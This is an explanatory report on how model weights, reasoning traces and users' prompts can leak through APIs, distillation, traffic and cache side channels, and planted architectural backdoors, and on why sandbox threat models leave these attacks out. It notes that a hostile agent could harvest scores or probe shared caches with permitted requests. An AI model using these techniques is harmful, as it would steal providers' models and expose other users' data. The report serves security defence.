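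Real scores contain rounding errors, which make every column look slightly independent. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which measures how much each independent direction contributes to Q. The contributions drop sharply after the d-th direction, because everything beyond it is rounding error. For five of six models with public weights, the method gave the exact width or one less. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

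### Results on OpenAI's models

Commercial services did not return all the scores. OpenAI's interface gave the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens, which are the scores all shifted by the same amount. Its logit bias option let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The team could boost a few tokens at a time into the top five, compare each with a reference token, and rebuild the whole score vector except for the shift. This took an average of one query for every four scores.

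OpenAI gave permission for tests on five models that were available in January 2024:

| Model | Width recovered | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | correct, not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | correct, not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

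OpenAI confirmed the widths of all five models. The team extracted the whole layer only from ada and babbage. To keep the other three models' weights secure, it estimated the cost of extraction without carrying it out. The paper's abstract gives a cost of under $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, but that figure fits only the cheaper of the two versions.

The recovered matrices differed from the real ones by less than 0.0007 on average after the team applied the G that gave the best match. Finding that G requires the real weights, so an attacker without them can't undo the transformation in the recovered copy.

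Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same weakness at about the same time. After Carlini and colleagues reported it, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the log probabilities would not have stopped the attack if users could still set the bias. They could recover a token's score by raising it step by step until the model chose that token. The most efficient version took 3.7 queries per score. Carlini's team suspected that other settings, such as the one that controls the randomness of answers, might leak scores too.

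### How much of a model one layer is

LLaMA 65B's last layer has 8,192 × 32,000 weights (about 262 million), or 0.4% of the model. In the 7-billion-weight version, which is half as wide, the last layer makes up almost 2%. For LLaMA 65B, the unknown matrix G has 8,192 × 8,192 entries (about 67 million), so about a quarter of the information in the last layer is also missing.

An attacker cannot run a language model with only its last layer. But the attacker learns the model's width, which tends to increase with the total number of weights, and could compare the layer before and after an update to see whether the provider has changed that layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences. They also saw no obvious way to extract more than one layer, since the rank argument does not apply to the earlier layers, which are not linear.

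One proposed way to remove the disguise relies on the fact that many companies store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits. Of all the possible matrices W·G, only one would fit the few values this allows. Finding it is extremely hard in general, although particular cases might be easier, and the attacker would still have only one layer.

### Copying behaviour by distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the answers of an existing one, the teacher. The developer collects prompts, records the teacher's answers and adjusts the student to make those answers more likely. For each token in a recorded answer, training reduces

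loss = −ln q

where q is the probability that the student gives to that token. If the teacher wrote "Paris" and the student gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.8 cuts the loss to 0.22.

Distillation trains the student without using the teacher's weights. The student may be much smaller than the teacher and have a different architecture, and its weights would not help anyone work out the teacher's. Distillation usually aims to match the teacher's performance on some task, not to produce a functionally equivalent copy.

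That may be all a competitor wants. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but argues that rivals use the same method to gain capabilities far faster and more cheaply than by developing them independently. The student runs on the competitor's own machines, where the original provider's safeguards and account bans don't apply. The leak-time formula is no guide to this kind of theft, because the competitor isn't transferring a secret of fixed size and stops when the student is good enough.

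Stealing the weights still has advantages over distillation. The weights contain the complete model, including abilities that nobody thought to ask about. A thief may also get the weights of a model that the company has never released, whereas distillation requires a model the attacker can query. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use.

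Distillers particularly want reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its final answer, because they show the student model how to reach the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI hide the full traces from users, who may instead receive a summary or encrypted data that the service can read later in the conversation. Several of the campaigns reported in 2026 tried to recover the hidden text by prompting a model to write it out.

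### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In its September report, Anthropic described further activity by seven Chinese companies and gave figures for five of them:

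| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

On 30 September, OpenAI reported a smaller and more specialised campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It said the operators tried to extract protected reasoning but did not break its encryption or compromise a database. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, they made 16,000 requests designed to extract reasoning, from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI didn't say how many requests succeeded. It linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the campaign.

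The NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name six companies that they say extracted billions of tokens from American models, and describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of obtaining the data.

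### How far to trust the figures

The counts of exchanges come from the developers, who compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic says it identified the companies through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms, but outsiders can't check this against Anthropic's logs. Moonshot has denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has rejected the accusations. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the American developers also face accusations of training on other people's data without permission.

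Anthropic's counts for Alibaba depend on which traffic it attributes to the company. In an earlier letter to US senators, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges from April to June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The September report gives 151 million for May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. July alone can't explain the increase, because even at the peak rate every day it would add only about 93 million. The rest of the increase probably came from a surge in late June that the letter missed, or from traffic that Anthropic linked to Alibaba only afterwards. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice.

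The totals also measure how much the companies used Claude, but only loosely how much their models learned from it, because an exchange may not become a training example. Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and, according to Anthropic, saved at least some of the exchanges. Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up text it had already collected.

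The government advisory says that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the models it lists include GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, months after R1. At least part of the list must therefore refer to a later period or a different DeepSeek model.

The best independent evidence that attackers could extract hidden reasoning comes from a July 2026 test of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers found that a weaker model would write out, in plain text, the encrypted reasoning of a stronger model from the same company. OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses reported to it, and the researchers could no longer repeat the attacks after all three companies had acknowledged the report. The experiment isn't evidence of who has used this method or how often.

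Anthropic said on 12 October that new safeguards had cut the reasoning text harvested from Claude by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that the figure comes from internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the safeguards will hold. The safeguards may also have pushed copiers to other models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI turned to OpenAI's model instead, but these claims rely largely on anonymous sources.

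It seems safe to conclude that large-scale distillation takes place and that the accused companies had strong reasons to try it. It is much less certain how much of any particular model's ability came from training on the answers of another company's model.

### Queries from inside a sandbox

An agent's sandbox can do little about any of this, because every query is a permitted request. If the harness runs inside the sandbox, the network policy has to let it reach the model, and other programs in the sandbox may be able to use the same route. The proxy that adds the login key receives a well-formed request to an approved address and cannot determine whether the answer will be used to fix a bug or train a competitor's model.

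An operator might notice the output-layer attack from the number of queries it takes. Finding ada's width took up to 2 million, which would keep one sandbox busy for more than two days at ten queries a second. Distillation is harder to notice this way because the requests can be spread across many accounts. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. Each account therefore sent at most about 860 a day on average, or one every 100 seconds, a rate an ordinary coding agent could easily match.

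Anthropic says that a single prompt from an extraction campaign may look harmless, but that the pattern becomes clear when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Only the model's provider can see all those accounts together. The provider also decides how many queries to allow and which scores to return, and it can respond to a suspected campaign in ways that a sandbox can't. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists one such response, which is to send suspected users to a weaker model without telling them.

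A provider can't see every way its model's answers are collected. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from applications and routing services between users and the model. An operator who sends an agent's requests through such a service may unknowingly be supplying a distiller, and the sandbox's log would show only an approved connection.

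A company that runs its own inference server is the provider, so it is responsible for the defence. If the server returns every token's score, a hostile agent can collect a table like the one for d = 2, one column per request, without breaking any of the sandbox's rules.

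## What response timing and traffic reveal about prompts

The side channels that are easiest to measure on deployed language models reveal prompts and answers, but almost nothing about the model's weights. An agent's prompts include the files it has opened and the output of its commands, which may contain source code, keys or a client's data. An attacker may learn something about prompts and answers by watching encrypted traffic, timing a shared cache, or getting a request into the same batch as another user's.

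### Token lengths in encrypted traffic

Services usually stream an answer, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the characters but not how many there are:

encrypted size = original size + a constant

Some services resend the whole answer so far with each new token. If three successive messages measure 240, 245 and 249 bytes, the second added a token of five characters and the third added one of four.

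Many sentences fit the same list of lengths. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) describe a sentence missing a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun, which has nearly 800,000 solutions. To find the most likely wording, they trained one language model to turn lengths into the opening of an answer and a second to recover each later sentence, using the one before it as context. They trained both on about 550,000 GPT-4 answers, whose stock phrases make guessing easier.

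In a test on 10,000 other answers, the attack got the topic of the opening segment right 54.5% of the time and came very close to the original wording 28.9% of the time. For whole responses, the figures were 38% and 5.5%, although the paper's abstract presents the higher figures as shares of whole responses. On live traffic from OpenAI and Microsoft services, the attack got the topic of the opening right 18% to 53% of the time. It did worst on OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs.

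The team used a lenient standard, counting the attack as successful if it got the topic right. For example, they accepted a reconstruction that mentioned alcohol and "sleep patterns" when the original sentence was about alcohol and "liver function". They tested the attack on English prose, not source code or keys. A random key should be much harder to recover, because its token lengths reveal little about its characters.

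### Recognising a topic or a task

The sizes and arrival times of encrypted packets can reveal what a conversation is about. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked 28 models whether money laundering is legal, using 100 phrasings 100 times each, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the packets' sizes and timing, then tested them on phrasings held back from training. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97%, where 100% means finding every conversation on the topic without a false alarm and random guessing scores about 50%.

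Conversations on any one topic are rare in real traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. They estimated that an attacker could find a fifth of the target conversations on those 17 models with no false alarms. But for four of the models, the projected share of alarms that are correct falls from 100% to 10.5% if the attacker tries to find half of the target conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated conversations would produce that drop, and a test of that size can't show that false alarms are rarer than one in 10,000. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading.

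Agents also produce distinctive traffic because they call tools in sequence, as *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) points out. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts. Their classifier identified the kind of task up to 90.7% of the time, and could still detect it from one agent's traffic. However, the ten categories were known in advance, all the agents used the same small model in a laboratory, and the researchers assumed that the attacker could tell where each task began and ended. The classifier also identifies only the kind of task, which is much less useful to an attacker than the contents, such as the text of a contract.

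### Padding and larger messages

A provider can add random padding to each message, send tokens in larger groups, or wait and send the complete answer. Cloudflare added padding after Weiss and colleagues reported their attack. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or did not reply.

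The results for the 28 models predate these fixes. When McDonald and Bar Or tested padding on Microsoft-hosted GPT-4o mini, the classifier's score fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%, probably in part because padding doesn't hide timing. They still think an attack on a padded service is unlikely to be practical with current techniques. Grouping five tokens at a time worked better for most models they tested, but the score for OpenAI's own GPT-4o mini service was still 94.8%.

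If nobody needs to read an agent's answers as they are generated, its operator can turn streaming off. This hides the length of each token, but an observer can still see the answer's total size and how long it took.

The sandbox can't prevent the leak because it permits the connection to the model, and the observer is further along the route, perhaps on the same Wi-Fi network or at the internet provider.

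### A fast first token

A model must process the whole prompt before producing the first token of an answer. Servers store intermediate results from this work in a key-value cache and reuse them when a later prompt starts with exactly the same text, so the first token arrives sooner. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) found that, on one A100 GPU, the wait for cached prompts was 22% as long as for uncached ones. If customers share a cache, one can send a text and infer from a fast reply that someone else recently sent the same opening.

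Over the internet, other delays can hide the difference. Suppose an auditor has two accounts, A and B. In each cached trial, A sends a new random text, then B sends the same text and times the first token. In each uncached trial, B sends a text that neither account has sent before and times the first token. The times below are invented.

| Trial | Cached text (ms) | Uncached text (ms) |
|---|---|---|
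| 1 | 310 | 420 |
| 2 | 450 | 380 |
| 3 | 290 | 510 |
| 4 | 340 | 390 |
| 5 | 360 | 450 |
| **Average** | **350** | **430** |

The second trial alone would have misled the auditor, because the cached text was slower. The uncertainty in the difference between the averages is

standard error = √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

where n is the number of trials of each kind, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two columns, here 62 and 52 ms. After five trials the standard error is 36 ms, so a difference of 80 ms could still be luck. After 250 trials with the same spread, it would be about 5 ms, and the same difference would be 16 times as large as the error.

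Each trial needs a new text because B's own request also enters the cache. If B sent the same text twice, the second reply could be fast even if A had never sent that text. An attacker testing for one particular prompt therefore can't simply repeat the measurement.

### What audits of commercial services found

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, timed 250 expected cache hits and 250 expected misses, and compared the full distributions of times, not just the averages. They reported caching only if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 100 million tests. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers. At least five providers made changes after the team contacted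 them.

OpenAI was one of the seven because of a model that converts text into lists of numbers for search. The cache's behavior also revealed an architectural detail OpenAI had not published, that the model reads each token using only the tokens before it, but the audit revealed nothing about the values of the model's weights.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that connected to them directly. It did find sharing when requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers. OpenRouter used its own credentials, so each provider treated all of OpenRouter's customers as one organisation. OpenAI reported cached text in 4.8% of the tests between different OpenRouter accounts, and Groq in all of them. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider keys.

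Some providers state in each reply how many tokens came from the cache, so an attacker doesn't need to time the replies. In one of Fahey's tests on Groq, the cached requests were slower on average, but the reported counts still identified them.

Other gateways have the same problem as OpenRouter. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source gateways and found that none gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. With a shared credential, all five let one customer detect another's cached text at both OpenAI and Anthropic. On OpenRouter, 12 of the 28 model labels tested shared caches between accounts.

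### From detecting a prompt to reading it

A cache test can confirm that someone has sent a text the attacker already has, such as a leaked document. To read unknown text, the attacker has to start from a known opening and guess what follows. Agents' prompts often begin with such an opening. Sun and colleagues examined 17 public prompts from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode and found that all were over 1,024 tokens long, enough to meet common minimum lengths for caching before any private text begins.

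Guessing one token at a time would make a secret much easier to find. If a key has 20 tokens, each with 100,000 possible values, guessing the whole key could take 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, but guessing each token separately would take at most 2 million. This works only if the attacker can detect a single additional cached token. Gu and colleagues couldn't do so reliably, and one wrong token ruins every later guess. They considered earlier laboratory attacks unlikely to be practical threats, partly because one needed more than 200 measurements per token and cleared the cache between attempts.

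On one commercial route, Sun and colleagues recovered eight consecutive positions of a target they had planted, or 16 bits of information. A 256-bit key contains 16 times as much, and recovering it would also depend on how finely the service reports cached text and how long that text stays cached. Sun and colleagues warn against treating such obstacles as security controls.

### Separate caches

Gu and colleagues recommend giving each user a separate cache, which stops leaks between users. They expect this to preserve most of the speed gained from caching, because different users' prompts rarely begin with the same long text. Agents are an exception, since everyone using the same coding tool sends the same instructions first. Sun and colleagues therefore propose sharing the cache for the public instructions and separating it by customer for everything after them. In their model of agent traffic,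 this increased costs by only 1.7% to 2.5%.

Turning caching off is safer but expensive. In the agent tasks tested in *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), caching reduced costs by 41% to 79%, so an operator without it would pay 1.7 to 4.7 times as much.

A gateway may not be able to separate all its customers by credentials alone. According to Sun and colleagues, Anthropic separates caches by workspace on its own service but limits an organisation to 100 workspaces. A gateway with more customers would have to add a customer-specific marker to each prompt or let customers use their own keys.

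Even when each organisation has a separate cache, its members share it. A hostile agent using a company's account could test which documents other employees' agents have recently sent. These would be ordinary requests that the sandbox permits.

### Requests in the same batch

When a server processes several users' requests in one batch, each answer should depend only on that user's request, but a common method of saving memory can break this rule. Dynamic quantization converts the numbers inside a model to a less precise format while it runs. With 256 available levels, the gap between levels is

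gap = (largest value − smallest value) / 255

Some software calculates one rounding gap for the whole batch, so one user's input can change another user's output. For example, if an attacker's values run from 0 to 2.55, the gap is 0.01 and the server rounds 0.514 to 0.51. If another user's request in the same batch contains 5.10, the gap doubles to 0.02 and the server rounds the attacker's 0.514 to 0.52.

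In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) checked 1,680 model files from Hugging Face to see whether one input in a batch could affect another input's output. They found unintended leaks of this kind in 269 files and proved that 361 others had none for the input sizes they checked. Dynamic quantization caused the leaks, which the team called "potentially difficult to exploit".

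Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues later exploited this kind of leak in a laboratory (*Quantamination*, 2026). They recovered 99.6% to 100% of another user's tokens by comparing the attacker's output with the output each possible token would produce. The batch contained only two requests, and the attacker knew the model and received precise probabilities. Larger batches and differences between machines would make the attack harder on a commercial service.

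Operators can remove this leak by calculating a separate gap for each token, which many language-model servers already do. Foerster and colleagues found that one of the 8-bit modes in vLLM, a widely used inference server, used one gap for the whole batch by default. A company that runs its own server should check this setting.

### Planted backdoors

Küchler and colleagues also built deliberate backdoors, separate from the 269 unintended leaks. An attacker who can change a model's architecture before deployment can add operations that copy data between users when a prompt contains a secret trigger. The attacker can then receive or replace another user's answer. A variation made three small models repeat other users' prompts, and its best settings worked in 93% to 100% of tests.

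A backdoor can deliver another user's text directly, but it requires tampering with the model, unlike an unintended leak, which gives the attacker only a faint signal. Separate gaps for each token would not stop a backdoor. Küchler and colleagues recommend getting models from trusted sources and checking their architecture for connections between users.

In both kinds of leak, the data passes between users inside the inference server, while the sandbox handles only a permitted request and its answer.

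## Why sandbox threat models leave these attacks out

Sandbox developers have good reasons to exclude side channels, but those reasons don't apply to every installation, and a few developers do take responsibility for the problem. Sandbox developers' documents discuss side channels fairly often but hardly mention weight extraction.

### What the documents promise

gVisor's *Security Model* starts from the premise that any code on a machine may be able to exploit a hardware side channel, whether it runs natively, in a sandbox or in a virtual machine. gVisor relies on the host operating system and the platform to defend against hardware attacks and "in general" provides no protection of its own against side channels. It may hinder exploits that also need direct access to the host's system calls. The developers advise operators to follow the hardware vendors' guidance and keep the host's kernel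 and firmware up to date. This does help, because a host kernel built with defences against Spectre protects sandboxed programs too.

gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* explains which flaws receive a CVE, a public identification number for a vulnerability. The flaw must generally cross the sandbox boundary, the attacker must not have controlled the sandbox's configuration, and the same flaw must not occur in other sandboxes. A cache attack that works equally well from an ordinary container fails the last test. Stealing a weights file is different. The policy covers flaws that let a program read host files the operator hasn't shared, or send data out despite the sandbox's settings. If a bug in gVisor let an agent copy a weights file from the host, it would therefore qualify, although the policy never mentions weights.

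Firecracker, the microVM software Amazon built to run customers' functions and containers on its Lambda and Fargate cloud services, has a more ambitious threat model. In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) set out to run thousands of functions on one machine and protect them against "privilege escalation, information disclosure, covert channels, and other risks", as well as side channels in the processor. They argue that no single layer can stop all these attacks, so they give operators a list of settings for the host. They leave out power and temperature attacks, which anyone who adopts Firecracker has to plan for separately.

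Documents for agent sandboxes tend to be briefer. Union.ai's platform for data and AI workflows offers several isolation methods. Its *Security model* excludes timing, cache and Spectre attacks for all of them and refers anyone who needs protection to "hardware partitioning, not a sandbox". Coproduct's *Threat Model (25k plan)*, for an agent sandbox built on Firecracker, lists "side-channel resistance" as a non-goal without giving a reason. An operator would have to look up Firecracker's recommended host settings to learn what protection is available. Capsem leaves hardware side channels to the operating system and firmware (see the first section).

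None of these three agent documents mentions weight extraction, and neither do gVisor's two pages or the security section of the Firecracker paper. Coproduct's list of assets includes the host's files and secrets, the sandbox's data and the record of approvals, but no model. The tools' file and network rules still apply to a weights file, so these omissions don't mean that all the tools exclude weight extraction. However, they come with no promise of protection against someone who reconstructs a model from its answers.

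### A cache lookup is not a request

The most basic reason sandbox threat models exclude these attacks is that a sandbox decides whether to allow a program's requests, and a program can read from the cache without making a request. When a program reads its own memory, the processor carries out the read directly. A sandbox could examine every read only by simulating the processor, which would make most programs far too slow.

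A sandbox can still withhold some of the tools that an attack needs, such as a precise clock and a way to push data out of the cache. Cloudflare's *Security model*, which covers a service that runs customers' scripts, explains why this is difficult with native code (programs already compiled for the processor). The host can't forbid the x86 instruction that removes data from the cache. It can disable the instruction that reads the precise timer, but that would break many ordinary programs. Cloudflare accepts only JavaScript and WebAssembly, which its own software translates into native code, so it can keep both instructions from its customers. Coding agents usually need compilers, shells and native packages, so their sandboxes can't accept only these languages.

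Limits on memory and processor time may also hinder an attacker. Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023), in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*, think a memory limit could interfere with attacks that fill the cache to push out other data. They didn't test this, and Firecracker sets no particular limits by default. This first reason therefore justifies not promising protection, even though a sandbox can make some attacks harder.

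### The weights are usually on another machine

With a hosted model, code in the sandbox doesn't share a processor with the weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets up its agent tests this way. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation by the tools a model may use, its ability to escape to the host, and its access to the network. It has no category for hardware shared with the model, because the model runs outside the sandbox. AISI's main concern is currently that agents will damage infrastructure by accident, which doesn't cover cache attacks because they are deliberate.

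None of the sandbox documents gives this reason for excluding side channels. It follows from how people usually deploy agents and depends on the installation, not the sandbox. The same copy of gVisor may run on a laptop with no model or beside a company's inference server. A developer who relies on the weights being elsewhere should state that assumption. Even if they are elsewhere, the sandbox may share a processor with other secrets, such as another customer's login token.

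### Other people hold the controls

Several parties control the defences against side channels. Chip makers release new microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor. The host's operator installs it, configures the kernel and decides which programs may share a processor core. The model's provider is responsible for limiting attacks through the model's answers. A sandbox developer can recommend settings but often can't tell whether anyone has applied them.

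Weissman and colleagues tested how much protection Firecracker adds to these defences. They ran published attack programs directly on an Intel server, inside Firecracker microVMs and, where possible, from one microVM to another. They also switched various defences on and off. One was disabling simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets a processor core run two threads at once. Amazon recommends disabling SMT, but doing so can reduce a machine's computing power by up to 30%.

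| Attack from one microVM to another | SMT on | SMT off |
|---|---|---|
| One variant of Medusa | leaked | leaked |
| Spectre, using conditional branches | leaked | leaked |
| Spectre, using indirect jumps | leaked | no leak |
| Spectre, using return addresses | no leak | no leak |

The Spectre tests used the other defences that Amazon recommended. Medusa takes data from a small buffer in which the processor combines writes to memory. The variant in the table leaked data between microVMs but not between ordinary programs on the same server. The host's kernel could stop the leak by clearing the buffers when it switched programs, but turning on the same setting in the guest's kernel had no effect. Amazon's recommendations didn't mention this setting, although most versions of Linux switch it on by default.

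gVisor's documentation warns that extra hardware measures, such as virtualization, may not reduce the opportunities for attack, and in this case virtualization created one. The host kernel did appear well protected against Spectre attacks from a microVM, but that protection came from Linux code that runs each time the processor switches between the virtual machine and the host.

Weissman and colleagues concluded that Firecracker adds no defences beyond those in the host and guest kernels and the microcode, and that Amazon had overstated Firecracker's security. Amazon replied that additional measures protected its own services. It agreed that Firecracker doesn't provide this kind of security on its own, and planned to update its recommendations.

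The experiments don't show that Lambda or Fargate leaked. The team used one older processor and deliberately kept old microcode, because an update would have disabled a feature that some attacks needed. For the Spectre tests between microVMs, they also turned off memory address randomisation, which made suitable addresses easier to find. They simulated the absence of SMT by making both microVMs take turns on one hardware thread. Even so, Amazon and its critics agree that the protection comes from settings outside Firecracker, even though side channels are in scope. The list of those settings turned out to be incomplete.

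Others hold the controls, but they may not be using them. On a developer's laptop, the person who installs the sandbox is also the host's operator, and may not know that they are responsible for these controls under the threat model.

### Nobody can list every channel

To promise that no information leaks, a developer would have to know every way one program can affect another. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes this difficulty through a customer who gives private data to someone else's program and wants to stop the program from passing it on. Even if the operating system blocks every file and message, the program can leak the data by varying how much computing it does, because another program can detect the changes in the system's load. Lampson called such routes covert channels. Blocking them could take a lot of resources, so he suggested limiting their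 capacity if the customer could accept some leakage.

The US Department of Defense took up this idea in its criteria for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book (1985). At the higher security levels, developers had to search for covert channels and work out how fast each could leak data. Under the guidelines, less than 1 bit a second was acceptable in most settings, and more than 100 bits a second was high. The guidelines also recommended that systems be able to record the use of channels faster than 1 bit in 10 seconds.

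These limits concern programs that leak on purpose, but they are a useful comparison for side channels. The 2021 Spectre attack on Cloudflare leaked 120 bits an hour, or 1 bit every 30 seconds, which is too slow to require recording under the limits. The 2026 attack leaked 12 bits a second, which is above the acceptable rate but far below the rate considered high. The limits would not protect a cryptographic key, because a channel that leaks 1 bit a second can leak a 256-bit key in just over four minutes.

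Mathematical proofs of security can also leave out timing channels. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel whose developers have proved, with the help of a computer, that its code meets its specification. Another proof shows that a correctly configured system keeps information from flowing between programs that should be separate. That proof covers the memory and other state in its model of the kernel, but not timing channels, because the model doesn't include how long operations take. seL4's researchers have since worked on closing these channels by clearing and dividing the hardware that programs share, but this works only on processors that support it.

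Cloudflare's *Security model* acknowledges that processors also contain flaws that nobody has found yet. This is a strong reason not to promise complete protection, but a much weaker reason not to make a limited promise. For example, a developer could state which attacks a product resists and under what test conditions. Such a promise needs regular checking, as the jump in speed between the two attacks on Cloudflare shows.

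### Simpler routes are open

Attackers have little reason to measure a cache if they can find a password in a file. The agent breakouts disclosed in 2026 exploited software flaws, credentials and misconfiguration. A small team building a sandbox will probably prevent more harm by fixing the sandbox's file rules than by studying processor caches.

This is a reason to do the other work first, but it weakens as that work succeeds. On a service with strong software isolation, a side channel may be one of the few routes left. The attacks on Cloudflare read another script's memory even under the assumption that the JavaScript engine had no exploitable bugs.

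### When the sandbox has a GPU

Attaching a GPU reduces what a sandbox can check, even for explicit requests. gVisor normally handles a program's system calls with its own code, and its developers avoid passing specialised device commands to the host. They make an exception for GPUs because NVIDIA's driver is large and changes often, so gVisor doesn't try to replace it. Instead, a component called nvproxy copies the parameters of each driver command it supports and forwards the command to the host's driver.

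If the driver handles one of those commands incorrectly, a program in the sandbox may be able to exploit the bug. Once the program has set up its access, it can also send work to the GPU by writing to shared memory. gVisor doesn't inspect that work, so it can't distinguish matrix multiplication from code that times its own memory reads to spy on another program.

Any defence has to come from the driver, the GPU or how the operator divides the hardware. For example, NVIDIA restricts performance counters through a driver setting. Under gVisor's vulnerability policy, a driver bug that works equally well from an ordinary container isn't specific to gVisor and would presumably not receive a gVisor CVE, so an operator needs to follow NVIDIA's security notices as well as gVisor's.

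Firecracker's developers started from the code of another virtual machine monitor, Google's crosvm, and avoided the problem by removing its GPU support along with other device drivers they didn't need. A program in a Firecracker microVM therefore has no GPU to attack, but an agent that needs one has to run in a different sandbox.

### The case for taking side channels on

All five reasons depend on operators reading the exclusion and acting on it. Many people probably take "sandboxed" to mean "safe" and never open the threat model, and even those who do can miss the exclusion. Union.ai's table of recommended settings lists gVisor and a separate environment for each customer when customers may attack one another, but the exclusion of side channels appears further down the page. An operator who follows only the table could still run two hostile customers on the same processor.

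The objection is strongest against companies that run unrelated customers' code on the same machine. Agache and colleagues calculated that a server with a terabyte of memory could hold up to 8,000 of the smallest Lambda functions. Sharing on this scale makes the service cheap but also creates the opportunity for side-channel attacks. Customers can't see who else is using the machine or change the host's settings, so it would be unreasonable to leave the defence to them.

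This helps explain why the documents differ. Amazon and Cloudflare decide which customers share a machine, and both put side channels in scope. The gVisor and Capsem projects publish software that other people install, and they leave hardware attacks to the host. According to gVisor's vulnerability policy, a service built on gVisor may treat a problem as a vulnerability even when the gVisor project doesn't.

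### Frozen clocks at Cloudflare

Cloudflare Workers runs customers' scripts in data centres near their websites' users. Every script has to be available in every location, and some locations have only a few machines, so each machine holds thousands of scripts. According to Cloudflare's *Security model*, giving each script its own process could easily take ten times as much processor time. Many scripts therefore share a process, and V8, the JavaScript engine used in Google's Chrome browser, keeps their data apart. However, Google's V8 team has said that V8 can't defend against Spectre by itself.

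Cloudflare's engineers tried to make Spectre attacks too slow to be useful. A script's clock returns the time of its last input or output, so reading it before and after a million steps of calculation gives the same time. Scripts also can't run several threads, because one could count steadily and serve as a clock for another. Daily restarts move everything in memory, so an attacker has to find the secrets again.

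In 2021, Schwarzl and colleagues, including the architect of Workers, got around the frozen clock by using a clock on another computer. The script sent that computer a message before and after each measurement, and the computer recorded when the messages arrived. A read from the cache is only nanoseconds faster than a read from main memory, which is far too small a difference to detect over a network, so the attack repeated each leak 250,000 times. If each repetition adds 4 nanoseconds, the total difference is 1 millisecond, which a remote clock can detect after enough measurements.

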